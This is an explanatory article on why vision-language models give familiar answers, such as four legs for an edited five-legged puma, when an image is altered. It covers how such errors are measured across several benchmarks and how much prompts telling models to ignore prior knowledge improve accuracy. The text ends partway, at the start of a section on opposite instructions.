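# Debiasing Prompts for Vision-Language Models: When Telling a Model to Ignore Prior Knowledge Corrects Visual Errors

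## How prior knowledge leads a model to misreport an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its answer does not always come from the image. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a fifth leg to a picture of a puma, then asked five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI how many legs the animal had. All five answered four. All five also answered yes when asked whether this was an animal with four legs.

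A model that recognised a puma and recalled how many legs pumas have would likely answer four. *Prior knowledge*, or a *prior*, is what a model has learned in training about what is usually true, and here it contradicts the picture. The edited puma is a *counterfactual image*, meaning one altered so that the true answer differs from what is usually true of the subject. The ordinary version is the *factual image*. The *canonical answer* is the one that prior knowledge suggests, such as four legs for the puma or three stripes for an Adidas logo edited to have four. It is right for the factual image and wrong for the counterfactual one.

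A *debiasing prompt* tells a model to disregard prior knowledge and use only the image. Before their questions, Vo and colleagues placed a single sentence that forbids assumptions from prior knowledge and tells the model to "answer only based on what is visible in the image". Whether such a prompt can help depends on what went wrong between the model receiving the image and answering "four".

### From the image to the answer

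A common VLM design has three parts. The *vision encoder* divides the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that describe what the patches contain. A *projection*, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The *language backbone*, which is that language model, takes in the converted vectors, called visual tokens, along with the words of the question, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes one token, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that Vo and colleagues examined, an image vector has 1,152 numbers when it leaves the encoder and 896 after the projection.

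In this design, the encoder processes the image alone and the question goes only to the backbone, so the wording of the prompt cannot change what the encoder extracts. The backbone combines information from the image and from training into the same probabilities, and its answer for the puma depends on whether "4" or "5" has the higher probability.

Much of the prior knowledge is in the backbone before it processes any images. Vo and colleagues point out that developers often start from a language model trained only on text, and that Internet text contains many facts about how things look, such as that chickens have two legs and the United States flag has fifty stars and thirteen stripes. Other developers mix text and images from the start, which does not remove these regularities. Training on images also adds priors. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*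 (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes among them the usual poses of objects and layouts of scenes, so an object pointing straight up or down departs from the prior just as a three-legged peacock does.

The question about the puma asks how many legs "this animal" has, so the model must recognise the puma before any fact about pumas becomes relevant. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) put counting questions of this kind to two open models, with and without the edited pictures. Without a picture, the models gave the familiar count for 17 and 7 percent of the items. With the picture, which showed a different count, they gave it for 76 and 64 percent. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word ("parrot" became "animal"), and the results hardly changed. Naming the subject can still lower accuracy,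 which fell by 4.5 percentage points on average on the counterfactual images when Vo and colleagues wrote the name across the top of each picture. But the models seem to be misled mainly by recognising the subject, which they can do from the picture alone.

Recall causes an error only when a model answers a question about the image with what is usually true. *Visual CounterFact*, a collection of recoloured everyday objects, contains a blue strawberry, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes two questions about it. One asks what colour the strawberry is "here" (blue), and the other asks what colour a strawberry is "usually" (red). The model sees the same picture both times.

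### Prior-driven errors and perception errors

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) defines the conflict formally. For an image *I* and a question *q*, prior knowledge favours a statement *P*, while the image supports a different statement *E*. The model should output *E*. A *prior-driven error* occurs when the information behind *E* reaches the model but the model still outputs *P*. In a *perception error*, the model never extracts the needed detail from the image. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) uses "perceptual blindness" for the case in which the vision encoder misses the detail, so the language part never receives it.

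Ding and colleagues found both a prior-driven error and a perception error in the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In a separate request from the question itself, they asked the model to draw a box around every instance of the object concerned. A model can recall a number without using the image, but it has to place each box somewhere in the image. For a pig with an altered number of legs, the boxes matched the edit but the answer did not, which made the error prior-driven. Another question was about the colour of a swim ring, a very small object in a large photograph. When the image was limited to 256 visual tokens, the model's box missed the ring and its answer was wrong. It found the ring when the allowance was raised to between 1,024 and 2,560 tokens, so this was a perception error, and the remedy was more visual detail. Across all the small-object questions, the larger allowance raised the model's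 accuracy from 59 to 83 percent, while step-by-step reasoning left it about the same.

The swim ring case is easy to classify because swim rings have no canonical colour. Leg counts are harder because both kinds of error can produce the same answer. A model may say the five-legged puma has four legs because it relies on prior knowledge, or because it misses the fifth leg and counts the others correctly. Ding and colleagues show a bird with an added leg for which the boxes leave one leg out, so the familiar count may not have come from memory. How often each kind of error occurs is disputed. By the box test, most wrong answers on the images of Vo and colleagues were failures to see, but *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* reports that the models contained the visual information even when their answers followed the prior.

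The distinction matters because an instruction can act on only part of the process. Wang and colleagues describe a model's answer as a mixture of several routes. A model can recognise the animal and recall its typical number of legs, or it can find the visible legs and count them. The probability of an answer is then the sum, over the routes, of the probability of taking a route multiplied by the probability that this route yields the answer. Suppose there are only these two routes, that the model takes the recall route with probability *w*, and that the counting route gives the right number with probability *c*. On a counterfactual image recall is always wrong, so

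P(correct) = (1 − *w*) × *c*

A debiasing prompt is meant to lower *w*. As a hypothetical example, suppose *w* is 0.8 and an extra leg is large and clear enough that *c* is 0.9. The model is then right 18 percent of the time. If the prompt lowers *w* to 0.2, accuracy rises to 72 percent. If the leg is instead so thin or small that *c* is only 0.1, the same reduction in *w* raises accuracy from 2 to 8 percent.

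Real models may not divide so neatly into two routes, and an instruction might also raise *c* a little by prompting a more careful count, though it cannot restore a detail that is missing from the image vectors. Prior-driven errors may also persist, because the formula doesn't specify how much a sentence in the prompt influences *w*. It shows only that an instruction could reduce these errors if it changed *w*.

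### Why the problem stays hidden on ordinary images

On a factual image recall gives the right answer, and the same reasoning leads to a different sum:

P(correct) = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *c*

This is never smaller than *c*. Recall makes up some of the loss whenever counting is unreliable, as it often is in photographs. A grazing horse may have one leg hidden behind another. A bird may be a blur, or so far away that its legs cover only a few pixels. "Four" and "two" are still sensible answers, and a person would give them too. Prior knowledge helps with whole objects in the same way. Ding and colleagues describe a photograph of a mounted police officer from which an editor had removed the horse. In its written reasoning, the model inferred from the officer that a horse was there. That inference would be correct for almost any unedited photograph of a mounted officer.

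Experiments show that prior knowledge can help a model count correctly. Alzahrani and colleagues compared factual and counterfactual images with different numbers of parts to count. Accuracy on the counterfactual images fell from 69 percent when the correct count was two to 20 percent when it was seven or more, which fits the general difficulty VLMs have with larger counts. Accuracy on the factual images did not fall in this way, because the usual answer was correct regardless of the number of parts. Wang and colleagues reduced the prior's influence by giving two large Qwen3-VL models worked examples that encouraged counting from the image. Accuracy on counterfactual counting questions rose by about 30 points, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by 6 to 7 points. A prompt that actually suppresses the prior will probably also lower accuracy on ordinary images wherever the model counts badly.

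Priors help a model answer correctly on ordinary images, which hides whether it used the image. A model that says an ordinary puma has four legs may have counted them or recalled the number, and a test made of ordinary images scores both as correct. All five models in Vo and colleagues' experiment scored 100 percent on questions about the unedited pictures. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses humped camels and orange basketballs to argue that when prior and image agree, high accuracy may not show whether a model used the image. The difficulty persists in newer models. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the best score of sixteen models on the factual images of Alzahrani and colleagues, 96.9 percent, but scored 47.5 percent on the counterfactual ones, below two open models it had beaten on the factual images.

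Five-legged pumas are rare, but a model should be ready for such exceptions because in some tasks the exception is the thing to find. Sun and colleagues built a medical task of this kind from brain scans. Magnetic resonance imaging can record the same tissue in several ways, each with its own pattern of light and dark. The researchers replaced the tumour region in one kind of scan with the same region from another kind. A model that relies on the general look of the scan will name the dominant kind and miss the mismatch.

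### History

Research on the problem predates present-day VLMs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, examined a then-standard set of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without looking at the image or reading the rest of the question, would have been right 87 percent of the time. For most questions, they then collected a second, similar picture with a different answer, a precursor to the factual and counterfactual pair. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the questions so that the common answers in training were no longer the common answers in the test. Every model they tried did much worse, and one widely used model's accuracy dropped from 56 to 27 percent. The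 remedies of that time were new data and new architectures. Many of these models picked an answer from a fixed list and could not follow an instruction to look more carefully.

Earlier work on text also tried to correct this fault with an instruction. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 a passage naming Elon Musk as chief executive of Twitter and asked who held that post. The model answered Jack Dorsey, which was correct when its training data ended. They then altered passages so that each supported a new answer, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory. Among the replies that gave either the old answer or the new one, 35.2 percent gave the old one. Adding "based on the given text" to the question cut this to 16.6 percent. Presenting the passage as the words of a man called Bob and asking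 for Bob's opinion cut it to 11.0 percent, and the best combination, which also included worked examples with altered facts, cut it to 3.0 percent. Later work has turned partly to training, as in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025). Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, studied passages that contradict a model's memory and found that simple prompts did not make models treat a passage the same way when it was given as text and as a picture of the text. Fine-tuning helped moderately. Following the input can also make answers less accurate. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), false statements in the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from 79.4 to 22.4 percent. A debiasing prompt for a VLM likewise tells the model to follow its input, which is now an image.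 This task is different because the Twitter passage stated the answer in words, while a model shown the picture of the puma has to count the legs.

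## How the effect of a debiasing prompt is measured

Researchers measure the effect of a debiasing prompt by asking a model the same question about each counterfactual image with and without the instruction, then comparing the answers over many images. The size of the effect depends on which images they choose, how they word the question and how they classify the wrong answers.

### The test

The researchers first confirm that the model has the relevant prior knowledge. A model can't default to an answer of three stripes if it never learned that Adidas logos have three. Vo and colleagues showed each model 66 unedited pictures and asked what the subject was and how many of the relevant parts it had. For optical illusions, they asked for the illusion's name, the question that usually goes with it and the accepted answer. All five models passed, so they had this knowledge.

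The model then gets the counterfactual image with a neutral question that neither names the subject nor hints at the edit. For the animals, Vo and colleagues asked "How many legs does this animal have?" and told the model to put its number in curly brackets so that a program could extract it. They also asked every question in a second wording. When they added the subject's name to the question, changing "this puzzle" to "this Sudoku puzzle", the average accuracy of two models fell from 18.42 to 13.67 percent. The largest drop was on chess pieces, where the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 44.10 to 15.62 percent. Alzahrani and colleagues found almost no such effect, so the need for neutral wording may vary with the task.

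Finally, the researchers add the instruction and change nothing else. Vo and colleagues kept the images and model settings of the first run when they added their debiasing sentence. Sun and colleagues, whose comparisons vary the view of the image instead of the instruction, similarly require both runs to use the same model, type of question, prompt and set of images. They exclude failed requests, such as server errors, from the calculation and report them separately, because a failed request is not a wrong answer.

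A thorough test also adds the debiasing instruction to questions about the factual images, as Alzahrani and colleagues did with their instruction. Otherwise, a prompt that makes a model discount all its prior knowledge, even where it is correct, could look like an improvement.

### Accuracy, bias rate and other errors

Suppose a model gives *N* answers on counterfactual images. Of these, *C* are correct, *K* equal the canonical answer and *R* are wrong in some other way. Then

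accuracy *A* = *C* / *N*

bias rate *B* = *K* / *N*

other errors *O* = *R* / *N*

Every answer belongs to exactly one group, so *A* + *B* + *O* = 100%. The effect of an instruction is the change in each rate:

Δ*A* = *A*(with instruction) − *A*(without instruction)

The changes Δ*B* and Δ*O* have the same form. Since the three rates sum to 100 percent in both runs, the three changes sum to zero, and

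Δ*A* = −Δ*B* − Δ*O*

A lower bias rate therefore raises accuracy only if other errors do not grow by the same amount. Here is a made-up example with 100 counterfactual images:

| Answers | Without instruction | With instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Canonical | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Other errors | 10 | 37 | +27 |

This prompt looks successful if judged only by the bias rate, but nearly useless if judged only by accuracy. It moved the model away from the canonical answer, but the model then mostly miscounted. In the two-route formula given earlier, the probability of recall *w* fell, but the probability of a correct count *c* was low for the images where the model stopped relying on recall.

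Total accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. A net gain of three correct answers could mean that three became right and none became wrong, or that ten became right and seven became wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the answers for each image with and without the prompt.

"Other errors" can cover different behaviour too. Alzahrani and colleagues define them as any answer that is neither the true count nor the canonical one. Sun and colleagues also include evasive, contradictory and unreadable replies. If other errors rise after an instruction, the model may be miscounting or giving no definite answer, and a user would probably prefer the second.

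The bias rate is the share of all answers that are canonical, which is easy to confuse with the share of *wrong* answers that are canonical. In one of Vo and colleagues' tasks, 43 percent of all answers were canonical, compared with 56 percent of the wrong ones. The canonical share of wrong answers can rise even when a prompt helps, if the prompt reduces other errors by a larger proportion than canonical ones.

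### Three benchmarks and their baseline scores

Much of the evidence on these errors comes from three collections of counterfactual images: VLMBias (Vo and colleagues), CounterCount (Alzahrani and colleagues), and PriVE-Bench (Sun and colleagues). The table gives average results, in percent, without a debiasing prompt.

| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy, factual | Accuracy, counterfactual | Bias rate | Other errors |
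|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | 5 | 100 | 17.05 | 75.70 | 7.25 |
| CounterCount, four options | 16 | 91.6 | 49.5 | 39.1 | 11.4 |
| CounterCount, open question | 16 | 90.9 | 46.8 | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| PriVE-Bench | 8 | 74.5 | 37.6 | 58.8 | 3.6 |

VLMBias has 1,392 images in seven domains: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. For the animals, Vo and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw a side view of each species and then add one leg. They inspected the results by hand and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The inspection was necessary because image generators also have priors, and Gemini often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five. They made the flags, boards, illusions and grids with code, typically adding or removing a single star, stripe, piece, row or column.

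The five models' average scores ranged from 13.88 percent for GPT-4.1 to 20.25 percent for o4-mini. Accuracy differed far more between domains. It was 2.12 percent on animal legs and 2.26 percent on the rows and columns of game boards, but 26.25 percent on chess pieces. The overall accuracy of 17.05 percent is the plain average of the seven domain scores, so the 84 game-board images count as much as the 396 illusions.

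Two of the domains, including illusions, fit the idea of a counterfactual image poorly. Half of the illusion pictures are unaltered, so the well-known answer is correct for them. Models answered 78 percent of these correctly and 24 percent of the altered ones, for a combined score of 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Accuracy and the published bias rate for illusions add up to almost exactly 100 percent, so the bias rate seems to include wrong answers about the unaltered pictures, even though those can't be canonical answers. Without the illusions, average accuracy on VLMBias would be 11.4 percent and the bias rate 80.1 percent.

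In the patterned grids, one cell breaks the pattern the others follow, and the "canonical" answer is the number that would continue the pattern. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model could have learned that number in training. An instruction to ignore prior knowledge does not obviously apply here, since the misleading pattern is in the image itself. An average over all seven domains may therefore understate a debiasing prompt's effect on errors caused by prior knowledge.

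CounterCount has 554 pairs of factual and counterfactual images, covering 379 subjects in 17 categories. Alzahrani and colleagues generated each factual image with an image model, had the same model change the number of one part, and checked every pair by hand. Many of the edits are drastic, such as a giraffe with five heads or a gecko with one leg. Average accuracy was 42 points lower on the counterfactual images than on the factual ones, and 77 percent of the errors on the counterfactual images matched the subject's usual count. Models gave the usual count for 73 percent of the altered bugs but 9 percent of the altered houses and similar buildings.

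PriVE-Bench covers the existence of object parts, counting, fashion logos and patterns, common objects, and brain scans with swapped tumour regions. Its main evaluation uses 1,469 counterfactual images. GPT-5 scored 78.3 percent on the original images and 46.7 percent on the counterfactual ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7 and 46.6 percent. Counting had the highest bias rate, averaging 77.9 percent across all eight models.

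Sun and colleagues deliberately bring up the relevant prior in PriVE-Bench's prompts before asking the question, to see whether models still answer from the image. They describe this as a stress test and caution that it does not represent all ordinary use. In these prompts, a debiasing instruction would compete with the sentence that brings up the prior as well as with what the model learned in training.

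When models often fail on the original (factual) images in PriVE-Bench, their errors on the altered images are weak evidence that prior knowledge misled them. Average accuracy on the original brain scans was only 53.4 percent, so many failures on the altered scans may have little to do with priors. GPT-5 even did better on the altered common objects (85.1 percent) than on the originals (72.6 percent).

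### Can people see the edits?

The models' errors would mean less if people also missed the extra legs, so Vo and colleagues showed 78 volunteers ten animal pictures each, half of them edited. Volunteers who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs correctly in 93.75 percent of the edited pictures. Those who saw each picture for a fifth of a second were correct in 50 percent, and 34 percent of their answers were the usual number of legs, so people also fall back on what they expect when they get only a glimpse.

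This study covers only animal legs. It shows that the extra legs are visible, but it includes no human score for counting the stripes on an altered flag or the lines on an altered Go board, which would probably take longer than two seconds. The two-second result is also based on only 16 people and 80 answers about edited pictures.

Alzahrani and colleagues collected human answers for all of CounterCount. People scored 98.9 percent on factual images and 97.5 percent on counterfactual ones, but these scores use the majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes. The participants had also passed a trial of ten pictures, six of them counterfactual, so they knew the counts could be strange. The models had no such warning in the baseline test. The human scores are good evidence that the images are clear, but they somewhat exaggerate how far one unprepared person would outperform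 a model.

### Why the scores are not comparable

GPT-5 scored 30.72 percent on VLMBias and 46.7 percent on PriVE-Bench. The two tests used different images, questions and amounts of reasoning, so the gap may not reflect any difference in the model's vision. Vo and colleagues ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on VLMBias, while Sun and colleagues turned reasoning off for PriVE-Bench, or set it to the minimum where a provider required some.

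The question format affects how well a model can score by guessing. With CounterCount's four options, a model that guessed at random would be right 25 percent of the time and would give the canonical answer another 25 percent of the time. An open question about a number has no such floor. Format made little difference on CounterCount, where accuracy was 49.5 percent with options and 46.8 percent without, so it can't explain most of the gap in accuracy between CounterCount and VLMBias. Yes-or-no questions are riskier because VLMs tend to answer yes, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues excluded them. Vo and colleagues used them in a separate test ("Is this an animal with 4 legs?"), where the right answer was yes for every original image and no for every edited one. Models scored 100 percent on the originals and 25 percent on the edited images, a pattern that a tendency to answer yes would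 also help produce.

Scoring methods also differ. A program can score replies that give a number in curly brackets or choose a listed option. For yes-or-no and open questions in PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues used a language model that did not see the image to sort replies into correct, biased and other. GPT-4o-mini judged the commercial models and Qwen3-8B judged the open ones, so part of any difference in scores between the two groups could come from the judges.

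The edits probably matter more. A fifth leg on a four-legged animal or a fourteenth stripe on a flag is a small change, while four extra heads on a giraffe are hard to miss. VLMBias also includes boards with 32 chess pieces or 19 lines, where a model might miscount even without a prior. Alzahrani and colleagues criticise VLMBias for both its subtle edits and its high counts, and they mostly chose small numbers for CounterCount.

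The measured bias also depends on whether the edit adds or removes a part. On CounterCount, models gave the canonical count for 64 to 67 percent of the images with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. The wording may also contribute, since asking how many red cheeks a Pikachu has implies that it has some. The CounterCount result may not hold for other kinds of question, because on PriVE-Bench the removed-parts domain had a bias rate of 43.3 percent, well below the 77.9 percent for counting. The animal pictures in VLMBias are edited only by adding a leg, so they can't show whether a debiasing prompt helps a model notice that something is missing.

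The number of images can also mislead, because VLMBias contains every picture at three sizes. Its 1,392 images are 464 different pictures. Across the five models, accuracy rose only from 15.43 percent at the smallest size to 18.28 percent at the largest. For o4-mini it rose from 17.27 to 23.18 percent, so a researcher who tested only the largest size would report noticeably higher accuracy.

Benchmarks can disagree even on general conclusions, such as whether larger models are more biased. Vo and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two open families and found a higher bias rate in the larger model in both, with Qwen2.5-VL rising from 53 to 68 percent. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models were less biased in every open family they tested except Gemma 3. The two studies used models from different generations, so the disagreement may come from the models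 as much as from the images.

Scores on VLMBias have also risen quickly. GPT-5 scored 30.72 percent in 2025. In 2026 the Chinese technology company ByteDance published a comparison in which its Seed2.0 Lite scored 80.6 percent, Seed2.0 Pro 77.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5, Gemini 3 Flash 66.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 42.8. All of these models are older than GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Some of the progress may come from training on similar images, since VLMBias has been public since 2025. Higher scores leave less room for a prompt to help. A model that starts at 17 percent could gain up to 83 points, while Seed2.0 Lite could gain at most 19.4. An effect measured on the models of 2025 may therefore be quite different on newer ones.

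### How large a gain must be to count

The same model can give different answers to the same question, so its score varies a little when the same test is repeated. Vo and colleagues ran two models five times each on all of VLMBias. The average score was 19.54 percent for o4-mini (standard deviation 0.68 points) and 16.23 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (standard deviation 0.36 points).

Testing an instruction means comparing a run with it to a run without it, and the scores of both runs vary. If they vary equally, the difference between two runs of o4-mini has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.68, or 0.96 points. By the common two-standard-deviation rule, a gain of less than about 1.9 points in a single comparison could be chance. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the threshold is about 1 point. These figures are rough because five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Averaging over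 several models reduces the variation. If five models each varied as much as o4-mini, independently of one another, a 1-point gain in their average would exceed two standard deviations.

Recent models still vary by similar amounts from run to run, at least on ordinary images. In Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, three runs of Gemini 4 Neon at high reasoning effort scored between 93.4 and 94.7 percent, and three runs of GPT-6.2 Sol scored between 92.7 and 94.7 percent.

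The small standard deviations on VLMBias reflect stable errors rather than bad luck by models that were nearly right. On average, the most frequent answer to a question made up 91 percent of o4-mini's answers and 95 percent of Claude's. In five attempts, o4-mini was right at least once on only 30 percent of the questions, and Claude on 23 percent. When Vo and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence, o4-mini averaged 85 percent and Claude 98 percent.

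Rerunning a model also doesn't measure how much its score depends on the choice of images. Alzahrani and colleagues had their open models always pick the most probable next token, which should give nearly the same answers every time, but another 554 pairs would still have produced a somewhat different score. For one model with an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error from the choice of pairs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 554), or about 2.1 percentage points.

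A test of an instruction can be more precise than this because it uses the same images with and without the instruction, and only the images whose result changes add to the uncertainty. If *g* wrong answers become right and *l* right answers become wrong, the gain is (*g* − *l*) / *N* and its standard error is roughly √(*g* + *l*) / *N*. For example, if an instruction corrects 40 answers on 554 images and makes 20 others wrong, accuracy rises by 3.6 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the gain is probably real but could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 points. On VLMBias, *N* should be the number of different pictures, since a model that miscounts a puma's legs at one size will often miscount them at the other two. That leaves 91 pictures for animal legs, so a changed result on one picture moves the score by more than a point.

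## What the plain instruction changes

A debiasing prompt raised average accuracy on the altered pictures of VLMBias by less than two percentage points. Vo and colleagues put the prompt before every question. It begins "Do not assume from prior knowledge" and then restricts the answer to what is visible. The accuracies below are in percent, and the last column divides each gain by the share of answers that were wrong without the prompt.

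| Model | Without instruction | With instruction | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 | 19.72 | +3.70 | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59 | 19.29 | +2.70 | 3.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.25 | 22.25 | +2.00 | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88 | 14.38 | +0.50 | 0.6% |
| o3 | 18.50 | 18.94 | +0.44 | 0.5% |
| Average | 17.05 | 18.92 | +1.87 | 2.3% |

Some of these gains are too small to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2.70 points, well above its threshold of about 1 point. o4-mini gained 2.00 points, barely above its threshold of about 1.9, but its run without the instruction scored higher than its five-run average, and compared with that average it gained 2.7 points. If the other three models vary by similar amounts, the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro is real, while the half-point gains for GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 could be noise.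 The average gain is about four standard deviations or more, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is unclear why some models gained more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most and o3 the least, though both reason before they answer. Starting accuracy doesn't explain the differences either, since o4-mini started highest and gained four times as much as GPT-4.1, which started lowest.

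The share of the gap closed puts such gains on a common scale:

share closed = (accuracy with instruction − accuracy without) / (target accuracy − accuracy without)

The target for VLMBias here is a perfect score because its human study covers only animal legs. The instruction closed 1.87 points of the 82.95-point gap, a net correction of about two in every hundred wrong answers. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by more than the instruction raised it. For o3, the label lowered accuracy by 6.41 points, while the instruction raised it by 0.44.

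Vo and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, so the bias rate under the instruction is unknown. Without the instruction, 75.7 percent of answers were canonical, and about 70 percent of the remaining answers were correct. If about 70 percent of the non-canonical answers were still correct with the instruction, the accuracy gain would mean the bias rate fell by about 2.7 points. The bias rate could also have fallen much further if other miscounts replaced some of the canonical answers.

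There is no breakdown by domain either. If the instruction did nothing for the patterned grids and the illusions, the two domains it suits least, the average gain in the other five would still be small, at 2.6 points (1.87 × 7/5).

### An instruction that comes with a warning

Alzahrani and colleagues obtained a larger gain on CounterCount with different wording. They first told the models that "Some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic", then instructed them to "Count only what you actually see." With four answer options, the sixteen models' average accuracy on counterfactual images rose by 4.3 points to 53.8 percent. The bias rate fell from 39.1 to 34.3 percent.

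Because this test includes the bias rate, subtraction gives the change in other errors, a rise of 0.5 points. Over 554 images, the average model gave about 27 fewer canonical answers, 24 more correct ones and 3 more errors of other kinds. These are net figures, but they show that the models did not simply replace the canonical answer with a random number.

The two-route formula from the first section helps to interpret this. Suppose that every canonical answer comes from recall and every other answer from counting. The probability of recall, *w*, is then the bias rate, and the accuracy of counting, *c*, is the share of the remaining answers that are correct:

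without the instruction: *w* = 0.391 and *c* = 0.495 / 0.609 = 0.81

with the instruction: *w* = 0.343 and *c* = 0.538 / 0.657 = 0.82

On this reading, the models counted about as well as before and relied on recall slightly less often, which is the aim of a debiasing prompt. But about a third of all answers still came from recall, even though the models were told explicitly that the counts might be strange. This estimate is rough because a model that tries to count can also arrive at the canonical number by mistake.

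The same instruction barely changed people's accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues showed the warning and the order to a second group of participants during both the qualifying trial and the main task. This group scored 97.8 percent on the counterfactual images, compared with 97.5 percent for the group without the instruction, a difference of fewer than two images. The comparison is a poor test of how much a warning helps someone who expects nothing odd, because people had almost no room to improve and both groups had already seen six altered pictures in the qualifying trial. It does show that the instruction doesn't make people who can count the parts less accurate.

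On CounterCount, the models started 48 points below human accuracy, a realistic target, and the instruction closed 4.3 of those points, or 9 percent. Measured against a perfect score, as for VLMBias, it closed 8.5 percent of the gap, nearly four times the VLMBias share. Relative to starting accuracy, however, the gain was slightly larger on VLMBias. Accuracy there started so low that a gain of 1.87 points meant 11 percent more correct answers, while the 4.3-point gain on CounterCount meant 9 percent more.

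The two experiments also test different things. The VLMBias sentence forbids the use of prior knowledge but gives no reason to think that anything is unusual. The CounterCount wording never mentions prior knowledge, and it combines an order with a warning that some pictures may be altered. The warning makes unusual counts more plausible, so a model with weak evidence of a fifth leg has better grounds for answering five. For that reason alone, it could give more correct answers without examining the picture any more closely.

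Separating the effects of the warning and the order would require testing the same images with neither, with each alone, and with both. Neither group ran this comparison. The difference between their results could also come from the images, since CounterCount has many drastic edits and mostly small counts, or from the models. Vo and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2025, while Alzahrani and colleagues included Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from the summer of 2026. The later experiment shows that an instruction can still make a modest difference to recent models.

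### Asking the model to focus on the image

Researchers were trying similar prompts before VLMBias existed. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Cross-Modality Knowledge Conflicts in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied unaltered photographs of well-known subjects. A model might recognise the Sydney Opera House in a photograph and still answer a question about it differently than when the text gave the name. Larger models were more accurate but still showed this conflict. In one collection, by a conservative estimate, it affected 21 percent of the subjects recognised by a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters, 28 percent for the 13-billion version and 21 percent for the 34-billion version. Zhu and colleagues tried two prompting strategies for models that do not reveal their output probabilities. A method that adjusted those probabilities directly improved results more consistently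 than the prompts did.

A simpler prompt from the same year produced some of the largest gains reported for a plain instruction. In *Insight Over Sight*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a test called ConflictVis from 374 generated pictures of unlikely scenes, such as a waitress in a kitchen signing a bill. They asked a yes-or-no question, a four-option multiple-choice question and an open question about each picture. Their "Focus-on-Vision" prompt adds "Please focus on the visual information." after the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each type of question.

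| Model | Yes or no | Four options | Open | Average accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +12.3 | +1.0 | −1.1 | 80.5 → 84.6 | 21% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | +12.6 | +2.7 | −1.9 | 79.9 → 84.3 | 22% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | +12.5 | 0.0 | +1.8 | 84.6 → 89.4 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | +1.0 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 89.9 → 90.5 | 6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the three open models' answers to yes-or-no questions. A change of 2.7 points on 374 questions is about ten answers, so most of the other changes could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o scored 74.9 percent on the yes-or-no questions, so it had room to improve, but the prompt raised its score by only one point.

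The yes-or-no result has more than one possible explanation. A typical question was whether the waitress in the kitchen was signing a bill, which she was. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a question states an unlikely scene, a model denies it before making proper use of the image. Their prompt may have prevented this. But the questions describe what the picture shows, so the right answer appears always to be yes, and a prompt that only made a model more likely to say yes would have raised the score by the same amount. Questions about scenes the picture does not show would have distinguished between these two explanations. If the prompt did make the models use the images better, it is surprising that scores on open questions about the same pictures rose so little, although the models already answered most of those correctly.

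ConflictVis is also an easier visual task than VLMBias, since seeing that the waitress is holding a pen over a bill doesn't require counting. All four models were right about 80 to 90 percent of the time before the instruction, so they could usually get the information they needed from the image. This may be why the instruction closed at least a fifth of the gap for the open models, compared with about a fiftieth for the models on VLMBias.

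### Opposite instructions about the same image

Another way to measure an instruction's effect is to reverse it. If a model follows instructions, "use the image" and "don't use the image" should produce different answers whenever the image contradicts the model's other information.

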